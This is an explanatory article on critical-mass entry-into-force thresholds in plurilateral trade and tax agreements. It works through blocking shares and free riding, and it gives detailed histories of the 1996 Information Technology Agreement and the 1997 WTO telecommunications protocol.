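# Critical-mass thresholds in plurilateral trade and international tax agreements

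## What a critical-mass threshold is and why agreements use one

A critical-mass threshold is a condition that an international agreement takes effect only when its participants cover a set share of some economic activity, such as world trade in a product. Such conditions appear mostly in plurilateral agreements, which are agreements among some members of a larger body. That body is usually the World Trade Organization (WTO), whose 166 members normally decide by consensus. The standard example from trade is the Information Technology Agreement of 1996, which required its participants to account for about 90 per cent of world trade in the products it covered. In tax, a convention drafted at the Organisation for Economic Co-operation and Development (OECD) requires the ratifying states to hold 600 of a nominal 1,000 points, which represent shares of the parent companies that the tax would reach.

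A critical-mass threshold is part of a treaty's rules on entry into force, the moment when the treaty becomes binding on the states that have accepted it. Signature alone seldom makes a treaty binding. A state usually signs first and ratifies later, by depositing a formal document of consent once its domestic procedures are complete, and the treaty enters into force after enough states have done this. If a treaty does not specify how many are enough, the default under the general law of treaties is that every negotiating state must consent. According to the United Nations handbook on the final clauses of treaties (2003), that default has never applied to any treaty deposited with the Secretary-General, because universal participation is so hard to achieve. Negotiators instead set their own condition, most commonly a minimum number of ratifications, such as the sixty required by the founding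 treaty of the International Criminal Court or the two required by a 1956 convention on slavery.

### Counting states and measuring coverage

A threshold that counts states gives each one the same weight. That is harmless when each state's consent matters about as much as any other's, but countries' shares of a market are rarely so equal. Suppose 35 countries trade a product. Country A has 35 per cent of the trade, B has 25, C has 15, D has 9 and E has 6. Together they have 90 per cent. The other 30 countries have a third of one per cent each, or 10 per cent in total.

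Suppose five large countries account for 90 per cent of the trade an agreement would cover, and thirty small countries account for the rest. If the agreement needs thirty ratifications, the small countries can bring it into force without the five, but it will then govern only a tenth of the trade. The five cannot bring it into force on their own, because they would be twenty-five ratifications short. If the threshold is instead 90 per cent of trade, the five can bring the agreement into force alone and the small countries cannot. Some treaties set both kinds of threshold. The Kyoto Protocol on greenhouse gases required ratification by 55 parties, including enough of a group of mostly industrialised countries to account for 55 per cent of that group's emissions.

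According to the United Nations handbook, such conditions are generally meant to ensure that a treaty includes from the outset the states with a significant interest in its subject, its main funders, or the states needed to carry it out. The handbook adds that these conditions normally delay entry into force.

### The coverage formula

The coverage share is the participants' part of the activity divided by the total:

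coverage share (per cent) = 100 × (sum of the participants' activity) ÷ (sum of all countries' activity)

The division is trivial. The disputes are about what goes into it.

Negotiators first have to choose which activity the threshold will measure. Exports, imports, production and consumption can rank the same countries differently. A country that imports a product but exports none of it adds nothing towards a threshold based on exports. The International Cocoa Agreement of 2001 used two thresholds, 80 per cent of exports and 60 per cent of imports, so that it could not start without both producers and consumers. Negotiators also have to choose the total from which the share is calculated. The Kyoto Protocol's 55 per cent threshold was a share of the listed countries' emissions, not of the world's.

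A threshold also needs a base year. Using a fixed past year keeps the target from changing while governments ratify, which may take years, but the market changes in the meantime. The Kyoto Protocol, concluded in 1997, used 1990 emissions, and the Montreal Protocol on the ozone layer, concluded in 1987, used 1986 consumption.

Someone must also calculate whether the threshold has been met, and treaties differ in how much of that calculation they leave open. The Food Aid Convention of 1999 listed each donor's commitment in its text and required 75 per cent of the total, so anyone could add up the commitments of the donors that had ratified. The Kyoto Protocol relied on figures that governments had reported by the day it was adopted. The Montreal Protocol did not define its key phrase, "estimated global consumption". The Secretary-General, who as depositary receives the ratifications and announces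 the result, waited for confirmation based on the parties' own information before declaring the condition met. This worked because nobody contested the figures, but a similar undefined term could delay a treaty if the margin were narrow and a hostile government disputed the calculation.

### Most-favoured-nation treatment and free riding

Trade negotiators care about coverage partly because the WTO's most-favoured-nation (MFN) rule requires a member to extend any concession it gives one country to all members. If A, B, C, D and E agree to abolish their tariffs on the invented product, exporters in the thirty small countries can sell duty-free in all five markets, while their own governments keep their existing tariffs. Benefiting from an agreement without taking on its obligations is called free riding.

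Ludema and Mayda (2009), in *Do countries free ride on MFN?*, distinguish two kinds of damage from free riding. Some countries stay out of the talks, hoping to get the benefits anyway. Those that do negotiate cut their tariffs too little, because part of the gain goes to outsiders who gave nothing in return. In their model, one country imports a product, several others export it, and any of them may decline to negotiate. An exporter's willingness to take part is roughly proportional to the square of its market share, because a large exporter gains more from a given tariff cut and its presence makes the cut deeper. By that rule, an exporter with 30 per cent of the market is nine times as willing to negotiate as one with 10 per cent. Under the best negotiating system the model allows, only the largest exporters take part.

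Ludema and Mayda tested this on American tariffs for 1983 and for 1989 to 1999. They found lower tariffs on products that the United States bought from a few dominant suppliers, as we would expect if free riding holds back liberalisation. The evidence is indirect because public records don't show who bargained with whom over each product, so they had to infer participation from market structure.

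Some economists doubt that free riding matters much. Jacob Viner pointed out in 1931 that governments can define a product so narrowly that only one foreign supplier benefits. Kyle Bagwell and Robert Staiger have argued that if participants balance their concessions exactly, world prices don't change and outsiders gain nothing. Ludema and Mayda reply to Viner's point that the standard customs classification leaves little room for such narrow definitions, and that most products the United States imports come from more than one country. They reply to Bagwell and Staiger that exact balance requires a great deal of information, as well as policy tools that governments rarely use. Their tariff results give some support to both replies, because the data would show little sign of free riding if either device worked well.

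Large countries can free-ride too. Wong (2023), in *The Free Rider Effect and Market Power in Trade Agreements*, modelled four identical countries that negotiate under MFN and found that one of them always stays out. Once three countries with three quarters of the world have opened their markets to everyone, the fourth does better by keeping its tariffs. Wong's model has no entry condition. If the agreement required 80 per cent coverage, the fourth country's absence would leave the others at 75 per cent, so the agreement would lapse and the fourth country would have no tariff cuts to benefit from.

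### Open and exclusive plurilaterals

Plurilateral agreements come in two forms. An open plurilateral extends its benefits to all WTO members, as the MFN rule requires, and an exclusive one keeps them for the participants. Excluding non-participants could prevent free riding, but an exclusive agreement can enter WTO law only by consensus of all members, including those it would exclude, according to *Plurilateral Trade Agreements* (Adlung and Mamdouh, 2017). *Utilization of Plurilateral Agreements and Their Limitations* (Nakatomi, 2025) reports that no exclusive agreement has been adopted this way since the WTO began in 1995.

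An open agreement needs no such permission. Each participant can write its new commitments into its schedule, which is each WTO member's binding list of tariff or services commitments. The WTO circulates the revised schedule, and other members have three months to object that the change erodes their rights or puts obligations on them. *Delivering Plurilateral Trade Agreements within the World Trade Organization* (Hoekman, Winters and Ayele, 2021) notes that a participant can make its changes conditional on the others doing the same. A critical-mass threshold is a condition of this kind, expressed as a number.

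The participants in an open agreement therefore have to accept some free riders. Hoekman and colleagues expect them to do so when together they account for a substantial part of the market, so that each gains enough from the others to justify its own costs. Adlung and Mamdouh report that this usually means 80 or 90 per cent of the world market, a share that normally includes all the major traders. Negotiators use this figure by custom, and no WTO rule prescribes it. Nakatomi, who helped negotiate the Information Technology Agreement for Japan, likewise says that participants insisted on a critical mass because they had considered the cost of extending the benefits to everyone else.

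The main reason for a high threshold in trade depends on unconditional MFN, which is under unusual pressure in 2026. Spisak (2026), in *WTO reform after Yaoundé*, describes an American proposal of March 2026 to reconsider the rule, and a cautious move by the European Union's trade commissioner towards tying it to reciprocity. China called the rule the bedrock of the system. India, which has used its veto against exclusive plurilaterals, proposed guardrails for them in September, though Trade β Blog's *India proposes guardrails for plurilaterals* (2026) expected it to take a long time to tell whether Indian resistance was softening. The WTO (2026) reported that members were still discussing "foundational issues" in October, a heading that Third World Network had earlier linked to the American proposal. If members made MFN conditional, participants could withhold their concessions from outsiders,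 and the case for a high threshold would weaken.

### The blocking share

A threshold also determines which countries can block an agreement on their own. Suppose the threshold is *t* per cent of the activity and one country holds *s* per cent. If every other country joins without it, coverage reaches 100 − *s* per cent, which is below the threshold when *s* is greater than 100 − *t*. Any share above 100 − *t* is therefore a blocking share, which gives its holder a veto even if the drafters did not intend to grant one.

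Applied to the invented market, the formula gives the following.

| Threshold | Blocking share | Countries that can block alone | Most trade that can stay outside |
|---|---|---|---|
| 60 per cent | above 40 per cent | none | 40 per cent |
| 80 per cent | above 20 per cent | A (35) and B (25) | 20 per cent |
| 90 per cent | above 10 per cent | A (35), B (25) and C (15) | 10 per cent |

Raising the threshold from 60 to 90 per cent cuts the share of trade held by countries that can free ride from 40 per cent to 10, but it also raises the number of countries with a veto from none to three. Drafters cannot separate these effects. If the threshold is *t* per cent, countries outside a working agreement can hold at most 100 − *t* per cent of trade, so any single country with a larger share can block the agreement. Such a country cannot free ride, because there is no agreement without it, but it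 can hold out for better terms or refuse to join. Countries with smaller shares face much less pressure to join. Any one of the thirty small countries can stay outside a 90 per cent agreement permanently.

The number of countries with a veto at a given threshold depends on how concentrated the market is. Because market shares add up to 100 per cent, at most two countries can hold a blocking share at a threshold of 60 per cent, four at 80 per cent and nine at 90 per cent. In a market of twenty countries with 5 per cent each, no single country has a veto even at 90 per cent, but any three can block together.

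The choices behind the coverage formula matter most when coverage is close to the threshold. D, with 9 per cent, has no veto at a threshold of 90 per cent. If its share has since grown to 12 per cent, a later base year gives it one. D and E together hold 15 per cent, so if they form a customs union that joins as a single participant, the union can block the agreement even though neither country could alone. The thirty small countries together hold exactly 10 per cent, so the five large ones can go ahead without them if the treaty requires "at least" 90 per cent, but not if it requires "more than" 90.

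Strict conditions may keep an agreement from entering into force definitively. Of the six cocoa agreements that governments concluded from 1972 onwards, five had never done so when the United Nations compiled its handbook. Commodity agreements often started provisionally instead, among the governments that were ready to apply them.

### Why a tax agreement may need a threshold

Tax treaties have no general equivalent of the WTO's MFN rule. When a state agrees to give up or share a tax, it does so for its treaty partners, and outsiders have no automatic claim to the same treatment. The kind of free riding that worries trade negotiators is therefore a much smaller concern in tax treaties.

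A threshold is still needed for the other reason, which is to make sure that the states that make the treaty workable take part. Suppose an agreement lets the countries where customers live tax part of the profits of the largest multinational groups. Each group counts for the country where its ultimate parent entity, the company at the top, is resident. Let A to E be home to 90 per cent of these groups, and let the thirty small countries be mainly places where the groups sell. The thirty stand to gain revenue, so they have good reason to ratify. A head count of thirty would bring the agreement into force without the home countries of nearly all the groups it was meant to cover. Any participant that had abolished its own digital services tax, a national tax on the revenue of large digital companies, would have received very little in return. A coverage threshold prevents this by keeping the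 agreement out of force until enough home countries have joined. It also lets home countries block the agreement. If the threshold is 60 per cent, one country with more than 40 per cent of the parent companies can do so alone.

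## The Information Technology Agreement of 1996

The Information Technology Agreement abolished customs duties on computers, semiconductors, telecommunications equipment and related products. Trade in these products was worth about $600 billion a year when the first cuts took effect in 1997. Fourteen signatories, counting the European Union as one, announced the agreement at a WTO conference in Singapore in December 1996. They would go ahead only if enough other governments joined to cover about 90 per cent of world trade in these products. A little over three months later, participants accounted for 92.5 per cent. Negotiators had first proposed tying tariff cuts to a share of world trade more than thirty years earlier.

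### The 80 per cent rule of 1962

In 1962 the United States was preparing for a new round of talks under the General Agreement on Tariffs and Trade (GATT), the WTO's predecessor, in which its main bargaining partner would be the six-member European Economic Community. The *Trade Expansion Act of 1962* allowed the president to cut most duties by up to half. In agreements with the Community, Section 211 allowed the president to cut duties further or abolish them for any category of goods in which the United States and the Community together supplied at least 80 per cent of world exports. No earlier trade agreements law had granted the power to abolish duties, according to the US Tariff Commission's *Operation of the Trade Agreements Program*.

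Congress specified how to calculate the share. The president had to use the dollar values in the Commerce Department's trade figures for a representative period of at least two years within the latest five with available statistics. The calculation excluded exports from one Community country to another and trade with most Communist countries. The Tariff Commission decided which products belonged in each category. It could correct its decisions only until the president sent it the first list of goods for negotiation under this section, so nobody could redraw a category later to reach 80 per cent.

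The rule limited free riding less than one would expect from the figure, because the test counted American and European exports together. Suppose the United States accounted for 60 per cent of exports in a category, the Community 20 per cent and everyone else 20 per cent. The category would pass, yet outsiders would provide half of the foreign exports that could benefit from a lower American duty.

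Congress also fixed the Community's membership as of the date on which the president asked the Tariff Commission for its findings, which mattered because Britain had applied to join. The 1962 hearings of the Senate Finance Committee included a table of the categories that would qualify if five possible new members were added to the Community. In January 1963 President de Gaulle of France rejected British membership, so British exports remained in the world total without counting towards the 80 per cent. For example, if the United States had 40 per cent of exports in a category, the six Community countries 25 and Britain 20, the combined share would fall from about 85 per cent, or slightly less after removing trade between Britain and the six, to 65 per cent without Britain. The special authority now applied to few categories, and GATT members built the round around a general cut of 50 per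 cent.

The WTO secretariat's history, *15 Years of the Information Technology Agreement* (2012), traces the critical mass of 1996 back to this "dominant supplier" rule. The two are similar, but the 1962 test only limited what one government could offer. It counted exports alone and named the two suppliers in advance, and no agreement's entry into force depended on it. An American government account, *History of a Sectoral Initiative*, calls the Information Technology Agreement the first sectoral deal to use a critical mass. In earlier sectoral deals, interested governments had agreed on a product list without first setting a participation target.

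### How the four largest traders came to need others

Electronics had been one of the failures of the Uruguay Round, the GATT talks of 1986 to 1994 that created the WTO. The United States proposed abolishing duties on electronics, but the European Union refused, partly because European semiconductor makers objected. European duties on some of the products were also relatively high, so the EU expected Japan and the United States to make up the difference with concessions in other sectors. After the round, EU duties averaged 10 per cent on semiconductors and were 14 per cent on some chips.

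American computer manufacturers revived the proposal in 1995 and recruited their European and Japanese counterparts. The EU and Japan at first replied that they had enough to do implementing the Uruguay Round, but by December 1995 President Clinton and the EU's leaders had endorsed the idea. From February 1996, officials of the Quad, the four largest traders (the United States, the European Union, Japan and Canada), met in Geneva to work out an agreement.

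These talks stopped for part of 1996 because of a dispute over semiconductors. Japan and the United States had a bilateral semiconductor arrangement, due to expire that July, which the EU regarded as discrimination against its own chip makers. In return for supporting the wider agreement, the EU demanded a part in the renewal, talks on non-tariff barriers and compensation in other sectors. Work resumed only after Japan and the United States settled the semiconductor question in August and the EU reached an informal understanding with the United States in September.

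Even a united Quad could not have reached 90 per cent. *Information Technology Agreement (ITA)*, a set of slides by Tang, a WTO official, gives the leading traders' exports and imports of the covered products in 1996. The last two columns below add exports and imports together, first with and then without trade between EU countries.

| Trader | Exports (per cent) | Imports (per cent) | Both, with trade inside the EU | Both, without it |
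|---|---|---|---|---|
| European Union | 31.0 | 35.3 | 33 | 18 |
| United States | 19.8 | 22.4 | 21 | 26 |
| Japan | 14.9 | 7.4 | 11 | 14 |
| Singapore | 6.9 | 4.6 | 6 | 7 |
| Chinese Taipei (Taiwan) | 6.1 | 2.6 | 4 | 5 |
| South Korea | 4.7 | 3.6 | 4 | 5 |
| Malaysia | 4.0 | 2.6 | 3 | 4 |
| Canada | 2.3 | 3.6 | 3 | 4 |

The European figures are for the 27 countries that belonged to the EU by 2007, and the Secretariat's own calculation in 1997 may have used different data, so the table is only a guide. At a threshold of 90 per cent, any share above 10 per cent is a blocking share. The European Union and the United States each had one on every measure, and Japan had one on every measure except imports alone. Canada, the other member of the Quad, fell far short of one. Together the four held between 61 and 68 per cent of the trade, at least 22 points short of the threshold, and most of the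 trade they lacked was in East and Southeast Asia.

Since the tariff cuts would apply to every WTO member's exports, American officials repeatedly said that those with the most to gain ought to join. The EU listed twelve governments it wanted in the agreement, eight of them Asian. In a report from Geneva, *ITP Pact Nets Less Than 90% 'Threshold'*, Raghavan (1997) attributed the 90 per cent figure mainly to the EU's insistence. That is plausible, since the EU would be giving up its chip duties and had been asking for something in return since the Uruguay Round.

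### Bringing in the Asian exporters

The Quad approached the Asian exporters through Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation (APEC), which included the United States, Japan and Canada but not the EU. When APEC's trade ministers met in New Zealand in July 1996, they agreed only to consider the proposal. They could see that the Americans and Europeans disagreed, and nobody had yet shown them a precise product list. Hong Kong, South Korea and Chinese Taipei wanted an agreement that took account of developing countries' needs. Some other members wanted it to include the consumer electronics they exported, which the Quad had decided early on to leave out.

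Clinton and the Japanese prime minister, Ryutaro Hashimoto, then intervened in person. On 25 November 1996 APEC's leaders called for an agreement at the Singapore conference that would substantially eliminate the tariffs by 2000, with some flexibility in the detailed talks. The Asian exporters did not get consumer electronics included, but they did get better access to the large markets for the products on the list. Indonesia, South Korea, Malaysia, Chinese Taipei and Thailand, along with India and Costa Rica, could also keep duties on a few products after 2000, until 2005 at the latest.

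Raghavan thought the bargain lopsided. His second report, *IT Accord Tariff Cuts to Begin 1 July* (1997), recorded the worry that the WTO would be able to liberalise only sectors where the industrial countries were ahead. The exclusion of consumer electronics supports his view, but developing countries' later share of the trade does not suggest that they lost by the agreement. Their share of world exports of the covered products rose from 31 per cent in 1996 to 64 per cent in 2010, by Tang's figures, and China, which joined later, accounted for most of the increase.

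The Quad's own agreement was still in doubt when ministers arrived in Singapore. Less than a month earlier, the United States had begun a WTO dispute over European duties on computer network equipment and on personal computers with multimedia features. The two sides reached a preliminary deal on 11 December, Canada and Japan quickly endorsed it, and the fourteen signatories adopted the declaration on 13 December, the last day of the conference. As part of the settlement, the United States agreed to abolish its duties on spirits such as gin and vodka, which gave the EU its compensation in another sector after all.

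### The threshold in paragraph 4

The fourth paragraph of the annex to the WTO's *Ministerial Declaration on Trade in Information Technology Products* (1996) contains the threshold. It required participants to meet by 1 April 1997 to review the acceptances received. They would carry out the tariff cuts if participants representing "approximately 90 per cent" of world trade in the products had accepted by then. They also had to be satisfied with one another's timetables for phasing out duties. To count as a participant, a government had to submit a detailed draft of its commitments by 1 March.

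A footnote assigned the calculation to the WTO Secretariat, which was to use the most recent data available at the time of the meeting. A fixed past year like the Kyoto Protocol's was unnecessary because market shares would not move much in a process lasting less than four months. The annex did not specify whether "world trade" meant exports, imports or both, or whether it included trade between EU countries. Excluding trade between EU countries lowers the EU's share of combined trade from 33 per cent to 18 per cent and raises everyone else's, as the table shows.

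If coverage fell "somewhat short" of 90 per cent, the paragraph allowed participants to take into account how far the governments that had accepted represented the substantial bulk of their own trade. If coverage had reached only 87 per cent, for example, South Korea could have considered how much of its own trade in these products was with other participants. If nearly all of it was, the 3-point shortfall would have mattered little to South Korea, and it could reasonably have agreed to proceed.

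The participants had to decide at the meeting whether the conditions had been met. The Secretariat supplied the number but had no power to declare the agreement in force or to stop it. This made the threshold more flexible than a fixed percentage. Japan, with 11 per cent of combined trade, could block the agreement on paper, but if it alone had refused, the others would have had 89 per cent and could have decided that this was close enough to 90. In February 1997 Raghavan read the wording as giving the major traders some room to go ahead regardless. The participants could not have gone ahead in this way without the United States or the European Union, because the remaining 67 or 79 per cent would have been too far below 90.

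The annex also gave every participant a veto, regardless of market share, because participants had to approve each draft schedule by consensus. A small participant could therefore hold up a large one's schedule, and without the EU's schedule in particular, participants could not meet the coverage condition.

### From Singapore to the spring of 1997

The ministers in Singapore described their share of world trade in the products as "well over 80 per cent". CORDIS's *WTO agrees further global trade liberalization*, a European Commission news item, put it at 82 per cent, and the WTO's *Elimination of tariffs on computer products by year 2000 agreed* (1997) put it at about 83, which left them about 7 percentage points short of the 90 per cent threshold. The fourteen signatories were Australia, Canada, the European Union, Hong Kong, Iceland, Indonesia, Japan, South Korea, Norway, Singapore, Switzerland,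 Chinese Taipei, Turkey and the United States.

About fifty governments attended technical talks in January, where they disagreed about the product list. Malaysia asked to add video monitors and television cameras, Norway radar and navigation equipment, and Australia copper wire and optical fibres. The Quad refused any additions because it feared upsetting the balance its members had reached in Singapore. The other participants were unhappy, and the Quad offered them a review of the list beginning that October. At the end of January, coverage was still below 90 per cent. New Zealand and Costa Rica had agreed to join, but neither traded much in these products.

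CORDIS's *WTO Information Technology Agreement nears conclusion* reported that by the beginning of March, governments with more than 90 per cent of the trade in information technology products had submitted detailed commitments. Participants then checked one another's drafts line by line. Panama and Poland could not finish their negotiations in time. India, Malaysia and Thailand had asked to keep some duties beyond 2005 but accepted that deadline when other participants resisted.

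Another obstacle was a US reservation against the EU's schedule over the same network equipment and multimedia computers. The United States withdrew it shortly before the end, saying it did not want to delay the agreement. It could do so without giving up its claim because the WTO dispute it had begun in November was still under way.

When participants met on 25 and 26 March, 21 had already notified their acceptance, and four more did so during the meeting. The WTO's *Agreement on the Implementation of the Ministerial Declaration on Trade* (1997) records that the 25 approved schedules represented more than 92 per cent of world trade in the products (92.5 per cent according to the WTO's newsletter). The schedules covered 40 governments, because the EU's fifteen members shared one, as did Switzerland and Liechtenstein. The eleven newcomers since Singapore were Costa Rica, the Czech Republic,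 Estonia, India, Israel, Macau, Malaysia, New Zealand, Romania, Slovakia and Thailand. The participants agreed that they had met the condition, so they did not need the fallback for narrowly missing it.

Participants accounted for 92.5 per cent of the trade, so the loss of any one with more than 2.5 per cent would have taken coverage below 90. On Tang's figures, eight participants were that large, although only three had a blocking share in the strict sense. Malaysia is the clearest case, because it had not signed in Singapore. Raghavan put its share at nearly 5.5 per cent, while Tang's data imply about 3. Without Malaysia, coverage would have been about 87 per cent on the first estimate and 89 on the second. A blocking share is calculated as if everyone else joins, but in practice some governments always stay out, and each one that does gives more power to those still deciding.

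Malaysia does not seem to have used that power for long. According to Raghavan, its government was trying to attract American technology firms to a planned high-technology corridor and worried that staying out of the agreement would send them the wrong signal.

### Commitments through schedules

The declaration's annex required each participant to write its commitments into its existing WTO schedule, so the tariff cuts could begin without waiting for a new treaty to be ratified. Participants used a 1980 procedure for amending schedules, under which the Director-General certified a change if nobody objected in time. The new duty rates then had the same legal force as any other entry in the schedule. Although WTO panels do not enforce the Information Technology Agreement itself, any WTO member could bring a dispute if a participant exceeded those rates.

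The agreement also depended on domestic law. In the EU, the Council of the European Union's *Council Decision of 24 March 1997 concerning the elimination of duties* (1997) noted that participants with approximately 90 per cent of world trade had accepted the agreement. It approved the agreement and authorised the Commission to submit the new schedule, two days before the participants made their own finding. In the United States, the law implementing the Uruguay Round already allowed the president to adopt tariff cuts that American negotiators had proposed during the round, including those on electronics. On 1 July, Clinton (1997) announced in *Statement on the Proclamation Implementing the Information Technology Agreement* that he had put the cuts into effect by proclamation.

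Japan submitted its schedule changes in January 1997 and six participants followed on 2 April, but several participants first had to complete domestic procedures, which in some countries included ratification. The WTO did not certify ten of the schedule changes until 1998. The threshold therefore counted acceptances, including some from governments that had not finished the legal steps at home. If it had counted completed domestic approvals instead, the participants might have missed the April deadline.

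The count also included governments outside the WTO. Chinese Taipei and Estonia were still negotiating their membership, so they had no schedules to amend. The annex asked such participants to cut their duties on their own authority until they joined. Chinese Taipei became a member only in January 2002, and its 4 or 5 per cent of the trade may well have raised the coverage share from slightly below 90 per cent to above it. Until it joined, its trade counted towards the critical mass, but no WTO panel could enforce its promise to cut duties.

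### Later members and the outsiders

The agreement remained open after 1997, and by 2022 it had 55 participants representing 83 WTO members and about 97 per cent of world trade in the products it covers, according to WTO figures. Few of the newcomers joined solely for the agreement's own benefits. Some joined through the EU's enlargements of 2004 and 2007. The United States encouraged its free-trade negotiating partners, including Guatemala, Honduras and Panama, to join. Others joined as part of their terms for entering the WTO.

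China was by far the most important of these. From the start, the Quad had wanted China to join as part of its WTO accession, and ITI (1999), the American information technology industry's association, demanded that any deal on Chinese membership include the agreement. China held about 2 per cent of the trade in 1996. By 2011, according to Tang's figures, it had 29 per cent of exports and 19 per cent of imports, or about 24 per cent combined. If China had stayed out, the coverage share could not have exceeded 76 per cent that year.

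In that case, nothing in the agreement would have automatically suspended the tariff cuts, because its only test, in paragraph 4, applied once, in the spring of 1997. Participants would have had to accept a very large free rider or renegotiate. They avoided this because China wanted WTO membership, which existing members could withhold.

Mexico, with about 3 per cent of the trade in 2011, was the largest trader missing from Tang's list of participants, which dates from shortly after Tajikistan joined in 2013. Brazil, South Africa, Argentina and Chile were also absent, each with less than 1 per cent. According to the WTO history, duties on these products averaged about 7 per cent in a number of medium-sized markets outside the agreement, and governments there had kept the right to raise them to an average of about 33 per cent. Exporters in those countries could still sell duty-free to the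 participants. The participants had accepted free riding on this scale when they chose a threshold of 90 per cent rather than 100.

### What the coverage share measured

The agreement lists the products it covers in two attachments rather than defining information technology. Attachment A identifies 190 items by their codes in the Harmonized System, the international customs classification. Attachment B describes 13 more products in words, including computers and flat panel displays, and covers them wherever customs officials classify them. Another 42 items in Attachment A, mainly machines and parts for making semiconductors, are also covered wherever they are classified. The coverage share counts only trade in the listed products. Including televisions and video recorders would have changed both the total and the ranking of countries.

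The lists also make the share hard to measure, because governments collect trade statistics by customs code. Many codes include both covered and uncovered products, and a product described only in words may appear under different codes in different countries. Tang's figures leave out nearly all the mixed codes. He estimated the omitted trade at less than $140 billion in 2010, against recorded exports of about $1.4 trillion. An omission of up to a tenth hardly matters when coverage is 97 per cent, but it could have mattered in 1997, when coverage exceeded the threshold by 2.5 points. Even so, no participant seems to have challenged the Secretariat's figure.

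Updating the product lists proved harder than adopting them. Participants can add products only by consensus, so their shares of trade no longer matter. In December 1998, at the end of the promised review, 35 of 44 participants were ready to accept a package of new products, but India and Malaysia were not. The package failed, although India had barely 0.1 per cent of the trade in 1996. According to the WTO's *Information Technology Agreement* page, the lists stayed the same until 2015, when a separate group of more than 50 WTO members agreed to cover a further 201 products.

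As products combined functions, customs authorities began to disagree about whether the lists covered them. A computer that could receive television signals might be classified as a duty-free computer or a dutiable television. The negotiators had foreseen some of this, and most participants put a note in their schedules promising zero duty on the products described in or for Attachment B wherever their officials classified them. A committee of participants tried to agree on common codes for the 55 items concerned. By 2004 its experts had narrowed the options for some items to one, but in 2012 the committee had still not formally adopted any of the codes.

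Japan, Chinese Taipei and the United States took the EU to a WTO panel in 2008 over flat panel displays, set-top boxes with a communication function, and machines that print, scan, copy and fax. The EU had been classifying some of these products under headings that carried duties. The panel found in 2010 that the EU had committed in its schedule to duty-free treatment for many of them and had broken its commitments. The EU's trade counted in full towards the agreement's coverage throughout the dispute.

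India was the next large participant to face such complaints, when the European Union, Japan and Chinese Taipei each brought a case in 2019 over its duties on mobile phones and other telecommunications equipment. India argued that its obligations covered only the products listed in 1996, which in its view did not include newer devices. In April 2023 the panels ruled that the obligation came from India's own tariff schedule, and that most of the duties exceeded the zero rates bound there. India appealed the rulings in the European and Japanese cases to the WTO's Appellate Body, which had too few members to hear appeals, so those two rulings did not become binding.

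These duties did not affect the coverage share, because it counts a participant's trade in the listed products whether or not the participant honours its commitments on them. Tang put coverage at about 96 per cent but estimated that only about 90 per cent of information technology products were entering countries duty-free.

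## The telecommunications and financial services protocols of 1997

WTO members concluded two large services agreements in 1997, on basic telecommunications in February and financial services in December. Governments wanted a critical mass for both, as they had for information technology, but neither text sets a percentage threshold. The participants judged whether the offers covered enough of the market, and the United States had the most influence on that judgement.

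Governments restrict trade in services mainly through laws about who may operate, such as those that create a state telephone monopoly or cap foreign ownership of banks. Under the General Agreement on Trade in Services (GATS), each WTO member lists in its schedule the sectors it opens and the limits it keeps. MFN treatment applies to services too, but governments could still claim exemptions for telecommunications and financial services when the talks on those sectors ended. A government that thought others had offered too little could leave a service out of its schedule, claim an exemption, and then admit foreign firms only from countries that admitted its own.

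### The American objection of 1996

The Uruguay Round produced few commitments on basic telecommunications, the plain transmission of calls and data. Countries that had already opened their markets, above all the United States, would not commit to keeping them open until enough others made the same commitment. When the round closed in April 1994, ministers therefore extended the telecommunications talks to 30 April 1996. According to Spector's *The World Trade Organization Agreement on Telecommunications*, the United States offered foreign companies access to most of its market on condition that a critical mass of other governments made adequate offers.

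By the deadline 47 other governments had made offers. The United States judged 36 of them inadequate and objected that the offers left 40 per cent of world telecommunications revenue uncovered. Adlung and Mamdouh report the American claim as being that more than 40 per cent of revenue, and more than 34 per cent of international traffic, lacked *acceptable* offers. Their version fits the market shares better. According to Spector, the United States, Japan and the European Union had 75 per cent of world revenue, so the rest of the world could have accounted for at most 25 points of the gap. The Americans must have counted at least 15 points of revenue in the three largest markets as uncovered, presumably because they found parts of the European or Japanese offers too weak. The figure therefore depended on their judgement of the offers as well as on market statistics.

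SUNS's *Telecom Services at the WTO* (1996), a report in a Geneva trade bulletin, shows how loosely American officials used the idea of critical mass. Jeffrey Lang, the deputy trade representative, complained of a "lack of critical mass" but declined to elaborate, and his colleagues pointed to Indonesia and Malaysia, which had made no offers. The European trade commissioner, Leon Brittan, blamed the American presidential election, and European officials complained that the United States had introduced new licensing conditions for foreign companies at the last moment. Without an agreed threshold or a method for measuring coverage, the Europeans could not show that the Americans were wrong about it. A fixed percentage would have given them a basis for argument, but if it had counted every market with an offer, however weak, it might also have forced the United States to accept a deal it considered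 nearly worthless.

Renato Ruggiero, the WTO's Director-General, saved the talks by proposing that governments attach their existing offers to a protocol and then have a month, ending on 15 February 1997, to improve, change or withdraw them. The United States and the European Union then worked together to get better offers from others. By the WTO Secretariat's count, governments revised 32 of the 34 offers from 1996 (the EU's members shared one) and submitted 23 new ones, including offers from Indonesia and Malaysia. On the last day, the United States confirmed that it would join.

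The final package contained commitments from 69 governments. The WTO (1997) calculated that they accounted for over 91 per cent of world telecommunications revenue, which was about $600 billion in 1995, but only 82 per cent of the world's telephone lines. The Quad and Australia alone accounted for 77 per cent of revenue. All WTO members together accounted for 95 per cent, so the 69 governments had about 96 per cent of the revenue that a WTO agreement could have covered.

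The 91 per cent figure is not comparable with the American figure from 1996, because it includes each participant's whole market, whatever its government had promised. Greece and Portugal could keep their monopolies until 2003, and Bulgaria promised to liberalise only from 2004. India and Malaysia promised to allow less foreign ownership than their laws already did. Coverage had improved since April 1996, but nobody seems to have published a second estimate using the American method.

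### The Fourth Protocol and its late signatories

The commitments took legal effect through the Fourth Protocol to the GATS, a one-page text with the participants' schedules attached. It was to enter into force on 1 January 1998 if all 69 governments had accepted it. If some had not done so by 1 December 1997, those that had could decide, before the new year, whether to bring it into force anyway. Adlung and Mamdouh call the protocol a legal device for keeping all participants in the agreement. Governments had already judged whether they had critical mass in February 1997, when they chose not to withdraw their offers, and the unanimity rule protected the package they had approved.

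Many governments were late because they had to complete parliamentary approval or other domestic procedures. Spector counted fifteen that missed the deadline. The acceptance dates in the Dutch Treaty Database's *Fourth Protocol to the General Agreement on Trade in Services* suggest about twenty, including three EU members: Belgium, Portugal and Spain. The planned starting date passed while the governments that had accepted discussed what to do. SUNS's *Telecom pact to enter into force 5 February* (1998) reported that the United States at first resisted starting without everyone. On 26 January the United States agreed to go ahead, and Japan proposed 5 February as the new date.

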